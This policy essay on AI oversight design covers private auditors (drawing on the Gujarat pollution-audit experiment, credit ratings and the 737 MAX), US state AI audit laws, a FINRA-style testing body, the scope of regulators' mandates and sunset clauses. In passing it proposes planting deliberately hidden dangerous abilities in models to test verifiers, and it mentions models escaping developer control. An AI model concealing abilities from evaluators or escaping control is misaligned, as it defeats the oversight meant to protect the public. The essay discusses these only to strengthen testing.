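A regulator that can't hire enough testers can let private organisations do some of the testing. Those organisations can pay market salaries and change their methods without the long rulemaking that slows a federal agency. Wilf-Townsend calls these the standard arguments for third-party regulation of AI, and adds that a president can't dismiss the head of a private testing company. That argument grew stronger in 2026 because, since *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress can no longer protect the heads of most federal regulators from dismissal.

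Politicians would keep some influence, because somebody has to grant and renew the private tester's licence. Wilf-Townsend points out that this happens only occasionally, while the head of an agency can receive orders every day. Private testers would also give the public a second expert opinion. When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend two models in June, outsiders had to choose between evidence the government wouldn't disclose and Anthropic's self-interested reply. A tester that had already examined the models could have told them whether the danger was plausible.

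However, a private tester adds another agent to the chain of delegation, and its income may come from the developers it checks. Wilf-Townsend accepts that a badly designed private system could easily be worse than a well-structured public agency. A weak auditor's approval can make a developer look safer than it is, which critics call safetywashing.

### Three arrangements

The simplest arrangement is for each developer to hire its own auditor, as companies hire accountants. Illinois chose this in 2026.

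Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a "regulatory market" instead. The government would set target outcomes, such as a maximum rate of some harm, and license several private verifiers to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one. The verifiers would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and any that missed the targets would lose their licences.

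A third possibility is a single body that sets standards for the whole industry and tests every developer. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US brokers. The industry pays for it, and the SEC supervises it. A developer could not choose a more lenient tester, but the industry as a whole might influence the tester through funding and board seats.

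### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a new arrangement there with the state's pollution regulator in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no auditor could serve a factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, but factories paid an average of about 24,000 for an audit, so auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

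The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. Duflo and colleagues randomly moved 233 of them to the new arrangement and left the other 240 under the old one. The last two rows of the table come from the final round of audits.

| | Old arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
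| Fee in rupees | Negotiated, about 24,000 on average | 45,000 in the first year, then 35,000 to 52,500 depending on accuracy |
| Rechecks | Auditors expected none | Unannounced, for a random 20 per cent of readings |
| Readings truly within the legal limit | 56% | about 62% |
| Readings the auditor reported as within it | about 85% | about 67% |

Staff from engineering colleges did the rechecks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor. The gap between reported and true compliance was 29 percentage points under the old arrangement and about 5 under the new one. Auditors under the old arrangement reported that 7 per cent of plants were over the limit for airborne particles, while the rechecks showed that 59 per cent were. Almost three quarters of these auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a plant would pass without attracting attention.

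Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time. These firms also reported more violations at the plants that had not chosen them, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest auditors.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new group, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28 per cent fall. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings cuts the estimate almost in half, because part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Water pollution fell clearly, but air pollution did not, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters. Better audits helped because the regulator was willing to act on them. It usually threatened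 to close a plant or cut off its power only when pollution was many times over the limit, so the worst polluters had the most to fear from an honest report.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most, but reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors began to earn more for accuracy. Gujarat's regulator approved similar reforms in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits which factory.

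### What carries over to AI

An AI regulator could copy the rules on choice and payment almost unchanged, collecting the money from developers, paying verifiers a fixed fee that covers proper testing, and assigning them by lot from those with the right skills. Suppose three verifiers each have an independent 70 per cent chance of failing a dangerous model. The model passes 30 per cent of the time if the regulator picks one verifier, but 66 per cent of the time if the developer can quietly try all three and publish only the best result. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's business, and longer assignments would suit AI verifiers too.

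Rechecks are harder to copy in AI because they depend on a second team being able to measure the same thing. In Gujarat, a second team could sample the same chimney with the same equipment. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models. Models outgrow the standard tests, results carry uncertainty that testers don't report, and a model can change after it passes. If one verifier finds that a model can plan a serious cyberattack and another doesn't, the verifier who missed it may have been careless, or the one who found it may have had a better way to prompt the model. Paying verifiers to agree with a recheck would encourage them all to run the same tests and miss the same dangers.

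A report of danger is easier to check than a report of safety, since anyone with access can repeat the steps that produced the dangerous behaviour. The regulator could therefore pay a bonus for findings that others missed but can reproduce. It could also test verifiers on dangers it already knows about. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical paper by David Rahman in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. The regulator could similarly have somebody train a model to hide a dangerous ability and then give the model to the verifiers. A verifier that found nine out of ten planted abilities would deserve more trust than one that found four, although real dangers might be harder to find than planted ones.

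Random rechecks also work better when there are many audits. An audit team in Gujarat could visit up to 15 plants a year. If it falsified every report and each had a 20 per cent chance of being rechecked, the team would have a 96 per cent chance of facing at least one recheck. For an AI verifier with two clients, the chance would be only 36 per cent. But with so few audits, the regulator could probably recheck them all.

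Questions about a developer's conduct are more like pollution readings, because records can show whether it ran the tests it promised or who could copy its unreleased models. Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying processes and continuous monitoring rather than a single model at one moment. This makes the auditor's work easier to verify, though a developer can comply fully with a process that is itself poor.

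### Credit ratings and the 737 MAX

Companies that issue bonds and similar securities usually pay the agencies that rate those securities. Before 2008, the agencies gave their highest grade to many securities built from risky mortgages, and regulators let banks rely on those grades. Enormous losses followed when borrowers stopped paying.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest that who paid a rating agency affected its ratings. In one, Griffin and Tang found that an agency's monitoring team had judged complex securities more accurately than the team closer to its business side. The agency therefore had better information than its ratings reflected. In the other, Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. A handful of agencies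 dominated the market and each had a reputation to protect, but their ratings were still unreliable.

This is a serious problem for regulatory markets. Developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient verifier, and Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to revoke that verifier's licence when outcomes are bad. That can work for frequent harms, such as fraud, because a lenient verifier's clients would soon have higher rates of harm than other developers. Disasters are too rare for this. If a verifier's clients together have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, there is about a 90 per cent chance that they will have caused none after ten years.

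The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lacks the staff to examine every part of a new aircraft, so it has long authorised some manufacturers' employees to certify designs on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees were supposed to represent the FAA, but Boeing paid their salaries and decided their promotions. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. A House committee later found that some of the authorised employees had known of safety concerns but not told the FAA.

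The FAA had also left much of the software's assessment to Boeing without fully understanding how powerful the software had become. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the authorised employees individually and barred manufacturers from interfering with their work. An AI regulator that hands over testing also risks losing the knowledge it needs to judge the results, so it should keep enough testers of its own to repeat the most important tests.

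### Illinois and Connecticut

Illinois enacted its audit law on 6 July 2026. The law covers companies with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, from January 2028, hire an independent auditor every year. The audits test whether companies comply with their own standards (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). An auditor could therefore approve a company whose standards were easy to meet.

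The Illinois General Assembly tried to protect the auditor's independence in its bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which barred financial interests between the auditor and the developer and any payment that depended on the audit's results. But a developer that dislikes one year's report can hire a different auditor the next year. The arrangement is close to Gujarat's old one, which also had safeguards on paper. The Illinois version may still work better, because the public will see part of each report, and an auditor with other corporate clients would suffer if a scandal exposed its work as careless.

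The developer may remove sensitive passages before sending the report to the state. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the developer must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, but the law gives no state body an explicit right to see it. Officials may therefore be unable to tell whether the auditor missed something or the developer removed it. Illinois could fix this cheaply by letting a few officials read every full report in confidence. It could then start assigning auditors to developers at random once enough qualified auditors exist.

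Connecticut's law is closer to a regulatory market. It was enacted on 27 May 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law*. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) sets up a pilot programme that runs from July 2027 to June 2030. The state will approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that check whether AI models meet standards for preventing harm. Each applicant proposes which risks it will cover, what level of risk is acceptable and how to measure it. If the state approves the application, it signs an agreement with the IVO that fixes these terms.

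The pilot is voluntary for developers. A developer that takes part can use the verification as evidence if somebody sues it over an injury or property damage, but not against the state's attorney general. It loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required. Developers have some reason to avoid the most lenient verifier, since a court may give little weight to a certificate from an IVO with a poor reputation.

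The state can revoke an IVO's approval if a serious weakness in its methods lets a verified model cause the harm the IVO was meant to prevent. It can also revoke approval earlier if it finds the verification ineffective or misleading, which matters more for rare disasters. But the consumer protection department has to run the pilot "within available appropriations", so it may have little money to look for such weaknesses. The first evaluation is due by the end of 2028, after only 18 months. That may be enough time to learn whether developers take part, but not whether models become safer. Virginia has ordered a study of the same idea, and the FRONTIER Act would license IVOs nationally.

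### A FINRA for AI

*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), by Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis, proposes a single national body. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the US. Hassabis hoped to have the body running by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

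A model would count as frontier if it scored highly enough on benchmarks that the body chose and regularly updated. This would avoid tying the mandate to a fixed amount of computing power, but it would let a private organisation decide whom it regulates. Developers would help design the first tests, but Hassabis wants the body to eventually write its own secret tests so that developers can't prepare their models for them.

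*Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* (Peers) reports that several people whose companies the body would test or affect welcomed the plan, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Their approval may mean that the plan is sensible, lenient, or both. Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency that could block a release immediately, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), although the draft bill his company circulated that autumn would have required a court to agree to the block. Three days after Hassabis published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one.

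Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, think a FINRA-style body could work if its founders settle certain questions first. FINRA's rules require public governors to outnumber industry governors, but that majority may not last in practice because public members can acquire conflicts of interest. For example, an academic on the board might later accept research money from a developer. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore separate writing safety standards, building shared testing tools and doing the testing, and give the testing to established institutions outside the industry. They suggest pairing the RAND Corporation, which has long experience with classified research, with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

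They also want secrecy rules set before the first dangerous finding. The public would see a rating, the developer would see the detailed findings, and only people with security clearance would see the most sensitive details. Without such rules, officials tend to classify more and more. Congress should also give its own cleared specialists access to all three levels, or it will depend on a private body even more than it now depends on CAISSI.

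### How much a private body may decide

The US Constitution limits how much power Congress can give to private organisations. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and their workers set hours and wages for everyone else in the industry. Private bodies may help with regulation if a public authority keeps the final decision. The Court applied this rule in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. A private company calculated how much money the telephone subsidy scheme needed, but the Federal Communications Commission could accept, change or reject its figures.

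A private body that could by itself keep a model off the market would probably break this rule. In a 2024 case about the brokerage firm Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Expulsion can put a broker out of business, and a failed test could do the same to a developer. The private authority that regulates horse racing raised a similar problem. After an appeals court ruled against the scheme in 2022, Congress gave the Federal Trade Commission the power to change the authority's rules.

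*Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, traces how this kind of supervision changed the regulation of brokers. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, said the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". Congress later extended the approach to brokers who traded outside the exchanges, which led to the private association that became FINRA. But self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to approve, review and rewrite the private bodies' rules. FINRA still does much of the daily work, but the government increasingly decides how that work is done.

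Frazier accepts that some of this shift was justified, but warns that it undermines the case for a private body. A loosely supervised body would use public power without answering to the public, while tight supervision would add the approvals, appeals and delays that the body was meant to avoid.

His solution is to divide the testing among several specialised private bodies, for instance one for cybersecurity under the federal cybersecurity agency and another for biology under the health department. CAISSI would decide which models count as frontier and set minimum tests. Either only a federal agency could block a release or impose a penalty, or a private body's decision to do so would take effect only after prompt agency review. Specialists would probably find more than generalists, but some risks span several specialties. No existing department obviously covers the risk that a model escapes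 its developer's control, so CAISSI would have to test for that itself.

Public control over the final decision also limits how much private testing can protect AI oversight from politics, because a president can dismiss the heads of almost any agency that supervises the private body. The more binding the body's decisions are, the more closely the agency has to supervise them. Private status can protect a finding that a model is dangerous, but it can't guarantee that the government will act on it.

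Congress could make such a finding harder to ignore. The statute could require a developer to wait 14 days before releasing a model if an accredited tester reports that it poses a serious danger. Within that time the agency would have to confirm or reject the finding and publish its reasons as far as security allowed. A president could still order the agency to reject the finding, but the testers would be free to tell Congress that they disagreed. The Alpine decision makes even a short automatic delay legally risky, because a private report would trigger it. To reduce that risk, Congress could let the agency lift the delay at any time.

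## Keeping the mission bounded while the risks change

The legislature has to decide which dangers AI testers should look for, whether the testing is done by a public agency or a private body. Testers given many aims may neglect the ones that are hardest to measure, but testers given a short, fixed list may miss dangers that appear later.

### Why agencies favour what they can count

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss a dispute over whether to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to neglect teaching curiosity and clear writing, which the tests don't measure. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the opponents can be right even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly, because the two kinds of teaching compete for the same hours.

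The same problem could arise for an AI tester who writes standard reports, which a manager can count, and also searches for unexpected dangers, which the manager can't assess. An extra hour of report writing is worth *v*₁ to the agency, and an extra hour of searching is worth *v*₂. Each extra hour on reports takes *k* hours away from searching, and the rest comes out of the tester's free time. If the manager can measure report writing exactly, the best bonus for an hour of it is

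*v*₁ − *k* × *v*₂

Suppose an hour of report writing is worth $100 and an hour of searching is worth $300. If each extra hour of report writing takes 15 minutes from searching (*k* = 0.25), the best bonus for report writing is $25 an hour. If it takes 20 minutes, the best bonus is zero. If it takes 30 minutes, the manager should charge the tester $50 for each hour of report writing, even though the reports are useful.

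The result is more extreme when the unmeasured task is essential. Suppose a tester will work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how the hours are divided. If the manager asks for 20 hours each on searching and reports, the tester will agree. But if there is any bonus for reports, the tester gives up money with every hour of searching, and so stops searching. Real testers care about more than pay, so few would stop entirely, but a bonus would still push them to search less.

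Holmstrom and Milgrom advise weakening rewards for the measured task or dividing the work between two people. One would do the easily measured tasks under strong incentives, while the other would do the rest for a fixed salary. If doing one task makes the other easier, rewarding the measured task helps both.

Biber's *Too Many Things to Do* (2009) applies this reasoning to agencies. Congress rewards and punishes them through budgets, hearings and changes to their powers, and it has to judge them by what it can see. Agencies will therefore do too little towards goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with more measurable ones. This can happen without capture, and even if officials share all of Congress's aims, because Congress can't be sure that they do.

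Biber's main example is the US Forest Service. A 1960 law required it to manage forests for recreation, water and wildlife as well as timber, but the service was slow to give the other goals as much weight as timber. Biber accepts that Congress encouraged this by asking for higher timber sales when setting the budget. He also blames the service's own culture and the professional training of its staff, who had little interest in developing ways to measure the other goals.

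### A testing centre that also promotes AI

The US testing centre, CAISI, has "Innovation" in its full name and belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American business. Suppose a centre like this has 30 testers, with 15 helping companies bring products to market and 15 searching for dangerous abilities. The head moves five from searching to helping. The centre then helps 80 companies a year instead of 60, and presents the increase as a success in its annual report.

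Suppose moving the five testers cuts the chance of detecting a dangerous ability from 80 to 65 per cent. If the centre examines 20 models a year and one of them is dangerous, it will miss one extra dangerous model about every seven years. Nobody may notice, because not every missed danger leads to harm. A head who wants a larger budget has an incentive to move the testers, and may sincerely believe that the search has not suffered.

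The two jobs would also conflict, because a tester who finds a danger may delay a launch that colleagues have spent months supporting. Some work serves both aims. Helping a developer protect its models from theft, for example, makes the public safer and the company stronger. A testing body can take on that kind of support with little risk, but another part of government should handle export promotion and help with launches.

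### The Atomic Energy Commission and its successor

The US has tried separating promotion from regulation before. In 1954, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission three main roles: continuing its weapons programme, promoting private nuclear power and protecting the public from radiation. During the 1960s, a growing number of critics argued that the Atomic Energy Commission's rules on reactor safety and plant siting were too weak. By 1974, supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should promote and regulate it, according to the NRC's history.

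In October 1974, President Ford signed the law that broke up the Atomic Energy Commission. The following January, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation, and a separate agency took over energy research and development. That agency became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

Four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not given "primary consideration to overall safety issues". NRC staff could finish licensing a plant without solving a safety problem if they labelled the problem "generic", meaning that it affected several plants. One NRC commissioner thought the agency was still geared to nurturing a growing industry.

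Holmstrom and Milgrom's model helps explain why the split was not enough. The NRC no longer had to promote nuclear power, but one of its tasks, issuing licences, was still easy to count, while another was not. Old habits also persisted after the split. Even in 2001, the NRC let the Davis-Besse plant postpone the inspection that eventually led to the discovery of its corroded reactor lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner expense had strongly influenced the decision.

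The split did mean that officials could no longer defend a lenient decision by citing a legal duty to promote the industry. In *Why the US must protect the independence of its nuclear regulator*, Burns, Macfarlane and Meserve (2025) call the NRC's safety requirements the global gold standard. All three used to chair the agency, so they are hardly neutral, but they know its work well.

In recent years the more common complaint has been that the NRC is too slow. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 told it to add to its mission statement a commitment to regulate efficiently and in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society (quoted in the NRC's 2025 report to Congress, *Mission Alignment*). The new wording had to stay consistent with earlier laws, including their requirement of adequate protection for the public. Congress also made clear it was not changing the agency's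 independence or expanding its authority, as the NRC's then chair noted in *Chair Hanson's Views on SECY-24-0083*.

In May 2025 President Trump went further in an executive order, citing the Act and claiming that Congress had already told the NRC to make "facilitating nuclear power" part of its mission, alongside reactor safety. Congress had not quite directed that. It had told the NRC not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily, which rules out precautions that cause delay without adding safety. Facilitating nuclear power is a separate aim that can compete with safety, much like the one Congress took away in 1974. The NRC is faithful to its mandate when it follows the Act, but not if it relies on the order to accept less protection than the law requires.

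Since then the NRC has concentrated on speed. It is introducing performance indicators to improve timeliness and revising individual performance plans to match. In October 2026 it set schedules for hearings on disputed licences, which had often taken years. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that most should now take about a year and the simplest about six months. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the next month the NRC limited its independent safety committee's work to new designs and important safety questions, partly to meet the order's deadlines.

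Another NRC rule from October lets reviewers directly use approvals that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has given to demonstration reactors. This avoids repeating work, and a working reactor provides better evidence than a design on paper. But the Department of Energy inherited the other half of the old Atomic Energy Commission, so the regulator will now rely partly on the judgement of a body that wants reactors built.

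People who study the NRC disagree about how much this matters. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, find gains in efficiency but warn that careless further changes could damage the agency's independence and public confidence. Breakthrough Journal's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* points out that the NRC was never fully independent of the rest of government. None of the October and November rules lowers the safety standard for reactors, but reviewers who know their speed will be measured may stop asking difficult questions. To guard against this, the NRC could have outside experts recheck a sample of approvals and publish how many hazards the reviewers missed alongside its speed figures.

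### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, leased seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and regulated drilling safety. It brought in about $13 billion a year and had about 55 inspectors for roughly 3,000 production facilities in the Gulf of Mexico. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the Gulf for almost three months.

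The case seems to fit Biber's theory, because the accounts record revenue every year but not the accidents that inspectors prevent. Within weeks the Interior Secretary announced that he would split the service into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue.

A Cato Institute review of *Structured to Fail*, a book by the public policy professor Christopher Carrigan, compares the service to Japan's nuclear safety agency, which both promoted and oversaw the country's nuclear industry. But Carrigan doubts that the combination of duties explains the American disaster. The staff who collected revenue worked largely apart from those who oversaw drilling. Presidents and members of Congress of both parties also wanted more offshore oil, so a separate safety agency would have faced the same political pressure.

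Later events partly support Carrigan's view. In 2016 Congress's auditors found that the new safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in how it investigated accidents and enforced its rules. Reorganising an agency does not give it inspectors, expertise or political support. Separation still makes sense for AI, because it removes one source of pressure and has few drawbacks, but a separate regulator with CAISI's $10 million budget would remain weak.

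### From AI Safety to AI Security

The UK government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to examine risks ranging from social harms, such as bias and misinformation, to the loss of human control over AI. In February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute. The ministry in charge announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would also set up a team with the interior ministry to study criminal misuse.

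The institute's published work changed less than its new name implies. It dropped bias in AI systems' answers, a subject of its early case studies, from its stated priorities, but most of its testing had already concerned weapons, cyberattacks, safeguards and systems that act on their own. It also kept working on problems that few people would call security. In July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for research into making AI systems act as people intend, and it has published research on how chatbots change political opinions.

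Ministers made this change, not the institute's staff, so it wasn't bureaucratic drift. It looks more like coalitional drift, because a Labour government narrowed a remit that its Conservative predecessor had set. But the institute had no founding statute, so there was no legislative bargain to depart from, and ministers, as its principal, were entitled to change its instructions. The change was also partly a correction, because the new name describes most of the institute's testing better than the original remit did.

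Ministers may have had other motives. In the title of the announcement, they promised to tackle security risks "to unleash growth", and they made it three days after an AI summit in Paris ended. Neither the UK nor the US signed the summit's declaration, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* by Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026). Under a statute, ministers would have had to defend the change in a parliamentary debate and a vote before dropping bias, though a determined government with a majority could still have done it.

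After the institute dropped bias from its priorities, existing regulators were still responsible for it, because the UK relies on them to oversee how people use AI. But they lack the institute's access to unreleased models, so they may discover a biased system only after companies have begun to use it.

### Telling mission creep from adaptation

British views of AI risk had already changed once. Ritchie and colleagues recount that in 2018 a House of Lords committee judged the real risks of AI to be "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines, and focused mostly on issues such as bias, privacy and the power of large technology companies. A regulator given its mandate that year might have had no authority over the dangers that led the government to found the institute five years later.

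A regulator can take on new work without mission creep if the work serves its original purpose. Suppose a statute tells a regulator to prevent AI from causing mass deaths. If the regulator used to test single models and now tests hundreds of copies working together, it has changed its method but not its purpose. Checking hiring software for discrimination would be mission creep, however useful the work is.

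Research on the same AI capability can fall inside or outside the regulator's mandate. For example, testing whether a chatbot can persuade a laboratory worker to release a dangerous virus serves the statute's purpose, but testing whether it can persuade customers to buy a more expensive phone contract does not. Before starting a new programme, the regulator should state in writing which statutory purpose it serves and which existing work will shrink to make room for it. Overseers can then question a programme with a weak connection to the statute before it has staff and supporters who will defend it.

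Adapting also means ending work that is no longer useful. A test that produces the same result for every new model provides little information, but officials may keep running it because it adds to the number of tests they complete.

### Ways to write the scope

| Scope | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| List of harms | Everyone knows what the regulator is for | Omits dangers that nobody foresaw |
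| Capability trigger | Follows the danger, whatever the model's size | Somebody must test a model to know whether the law covers it |
| Compute threshold | Developers know in advance whether it covers them | Misses small models that are dangerous |
| Duty to report other risks | Warns the legislature without giving the regulator new powers | The legislature may do nothing |

A list of harms works best if it describes outcomes, such as mass deaths, and leaves open how AI might cause them. A statute that lists "cyberattacks on power stations" would not cover an attack on water supplies. Congress could add "other harms of similar severity", but this phrase would encourage mission creep unless the statute defines severity, for example by a number of deaths. Several 2026 US bills define catastrophic risk this way.

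*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) warns that the criteria for deciding which models to register may not track risk. It cites an experiment in which a specialised chemistry model, running on a company's own server, produced 40,000 potentially toxic molecules, including some known chemical weapons, in less than six hours. A registration threshold that covered only the largest general models would have missed this model.

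A capability trigger could cover that model, for example by applying to any system that gives a novice substantial help in making a chemical weapon. But a developer that wanted to avoid regulation would have a reason not to look for that ability. Congress can combine the two approaches by using a compute threshold to decide which developers must test their models, and the test results to decide which further duties apply. The regulator would also need the power to require testing of a smaller model if it had specific evidence that the model was dangerous.

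A duty to report covers risks that the other methods leave out. Suppose testers looking for cyberattack skills notice that a model is unusually good at persuading elderly people to hand over their savings. The regulator would report the finding to Congress and the consumer protection agency, then return to its own work. Congress could decide whether to widen the mandate at once or at a scheduled review.

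This duty could itself lead to mission creep if officials started searching for problems outside their scope. Congress could prevent that by limiting reports to what testers find during their normal work and capping the time they spend on reporting at, say, 5 per cent. It should also require the responsible committees to reply within a fixed period, so that there is a public record if they ignore a warning. Reporting would be too slow for a new danger as severe as those on the list, so the statute could let the regulator use its existing powers against such a danger for 60 days while Congress decides.

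### A broad or a narrow mandate

Many people want an AI regulator to cover bias, jobs and privacy as well as catastrophic risks. Unfair decisions and leaks of personal data already harm people, while a catastrophe may never happen. Testers with access to an unreleased model could check for several kinds of harm at once, which would be cheaper than three agencies negotiating access separately. A broad mandate would also bring the regulator more allies. Civil rights groups, trade unions and privacy campaigners would watch its decisions and defend its budget, whereas few organised groups exist to prevent rare disasters.

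Supporters of a narrow mandate reply that the goals conflict. Guha and colleagues argue that people who propose to fix safety, bias, accuracy and privacy all at once ignore that many goals "cannot be jointly satisfied". For example, an agency that wants to measure racial bias needs data on people's race, which a privacy regulator may want companies not to collect. If Congress gives one agency both duties, it leaves the agency to decide which matters more. Guha and colleagues add that reforming other regulation may sometimes work better than regulating AI.

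They are also sceptical of some arguments for focusing on catastrophe. In 2024 they found that Wikipedia's pointers on creating a pandemic were much like those researchers had obtained from chatbots, and they noted that similar fears about synthetic biology in 2010 had not come true. AI models have become far more capable since that comparison, but the general warning still applies, because a narrow mandate helps only if it covers the right dangers.

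The multitask problem is the strongest reason to keep the mandate narrow. If the agency also handled bias and privacy, complaints would arrive every day from identifiable victims, and it could count how many it had resolved but not how many disasters it had prevented. By Biber's logic, the agency would gradually move staff from testing for catastrophic risks to handling complaints, even if everyone there considered those risks the most important. Job losses fit the mandate even less well, because no test of a model can show how many people it will put out of work, and the main remedies are taxes, training and benefits.

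Congress should therefore give the regulator that can block models authority over severe harms only, and leave bias and privacy to the agencies that already enforce the law on them. Those agencies will need help getting access to models, and two ways Biber describes for one agency to influence another could work here. As a "lobbyist", a civil rights agency could ask the AI testers to run a bias check during their normal access to a model, and could comment publicly on the result. As a "regulator", the civil rights agency could block the model's release until the developer fixed the problem. Biber expects the regulator role to secure better compliance but also to bring more lawsuits and delay. For harms that a company can correct after release, the right to request a test and publish the findings is probably enough.

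## Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

Even a mandate limited to severe harms will go out of date, and busy legislators may never update it. A sunset clause puts pressure on them to act by ending a law or agency on a set date unless they renew it. Gersen (2007) explains in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary laws differ from permanent ones only in that they expire if nobody acts.

In the first US Congress, Elbridge Gerry argued for an expiry date on a tax law. He warned that without one, the president or a single chamber could block the law's repeal. But with an expiry date, the president or a single chamber can end the law by blocking its renewal.

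*Federal Sunset Proposals* (McMurtry, 2002) traces the idea of using sunsets to prevent capture to William Douglas of the SEC. Douglas proposed to President Roosevelt that every agency should end within ten years of its creation, before the industry could capture it. Douglas recalled that Roosevelt "would always roar with delight" but did nothing about it.

### What happens if nobody agrees

The effect of a sunset clause depends on the reversion point, the rule that applies if the legislature fails to agree on anything new. In a hypothetical example, the majority in the legislature wants a policy at 6 on the strictness scale used earlier, where 10 is a ban on releasing new frontier models. The majority makes an offer, which the president can veto. The president wants 2 and will accept any policy at least as close to 2 as the reversion point is.

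Suppose developers have captured the agency, which now regulates at level 1, while the president wants level 2. Without a sunset clause, regulation stays at 1 if no bill passes. That is only 1 away from what the president wants, so the president will accept nothing above 3, and the majority settles for 3. If the law is about to expire and expiry means no regulation, the level falls to 0 if no bill passes. That is 2 away from what the president wants, so the majority can get 4.

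Suppose the agency has been faithful and applies 6. The majority then doesn't need a bill unless the law has a sunset clause. If it does, the president can let the law expire, and the majority has to accept 4 to keep it in force.

| If no bill passes | Result with a captured agency (at 1) | Result with a faithful agency (at 6) |
|---|---|---|
| The agency carries on as before | 3 | 6 |
| Regulation ends (0) | 4 | 4 |
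| A strict default applies (10) | 6 | 6 |

If the majority's loss is the square of the gap from 6, as in the delegation model, its loss under ordinary expiry is always 4. With no sunset, its loss is 9 if the agency is captured and 0 if it is faithful. The majority should therefore prefer ordinary expiry only if it thinks the chance of capture is above 4/9, or about 44 per cent.

A strict default does better in both cases because the president dislikes 10 so much that the majority can get exactly what it wants. The expiry date hasn't changed, so the reversion point matters more than the date.

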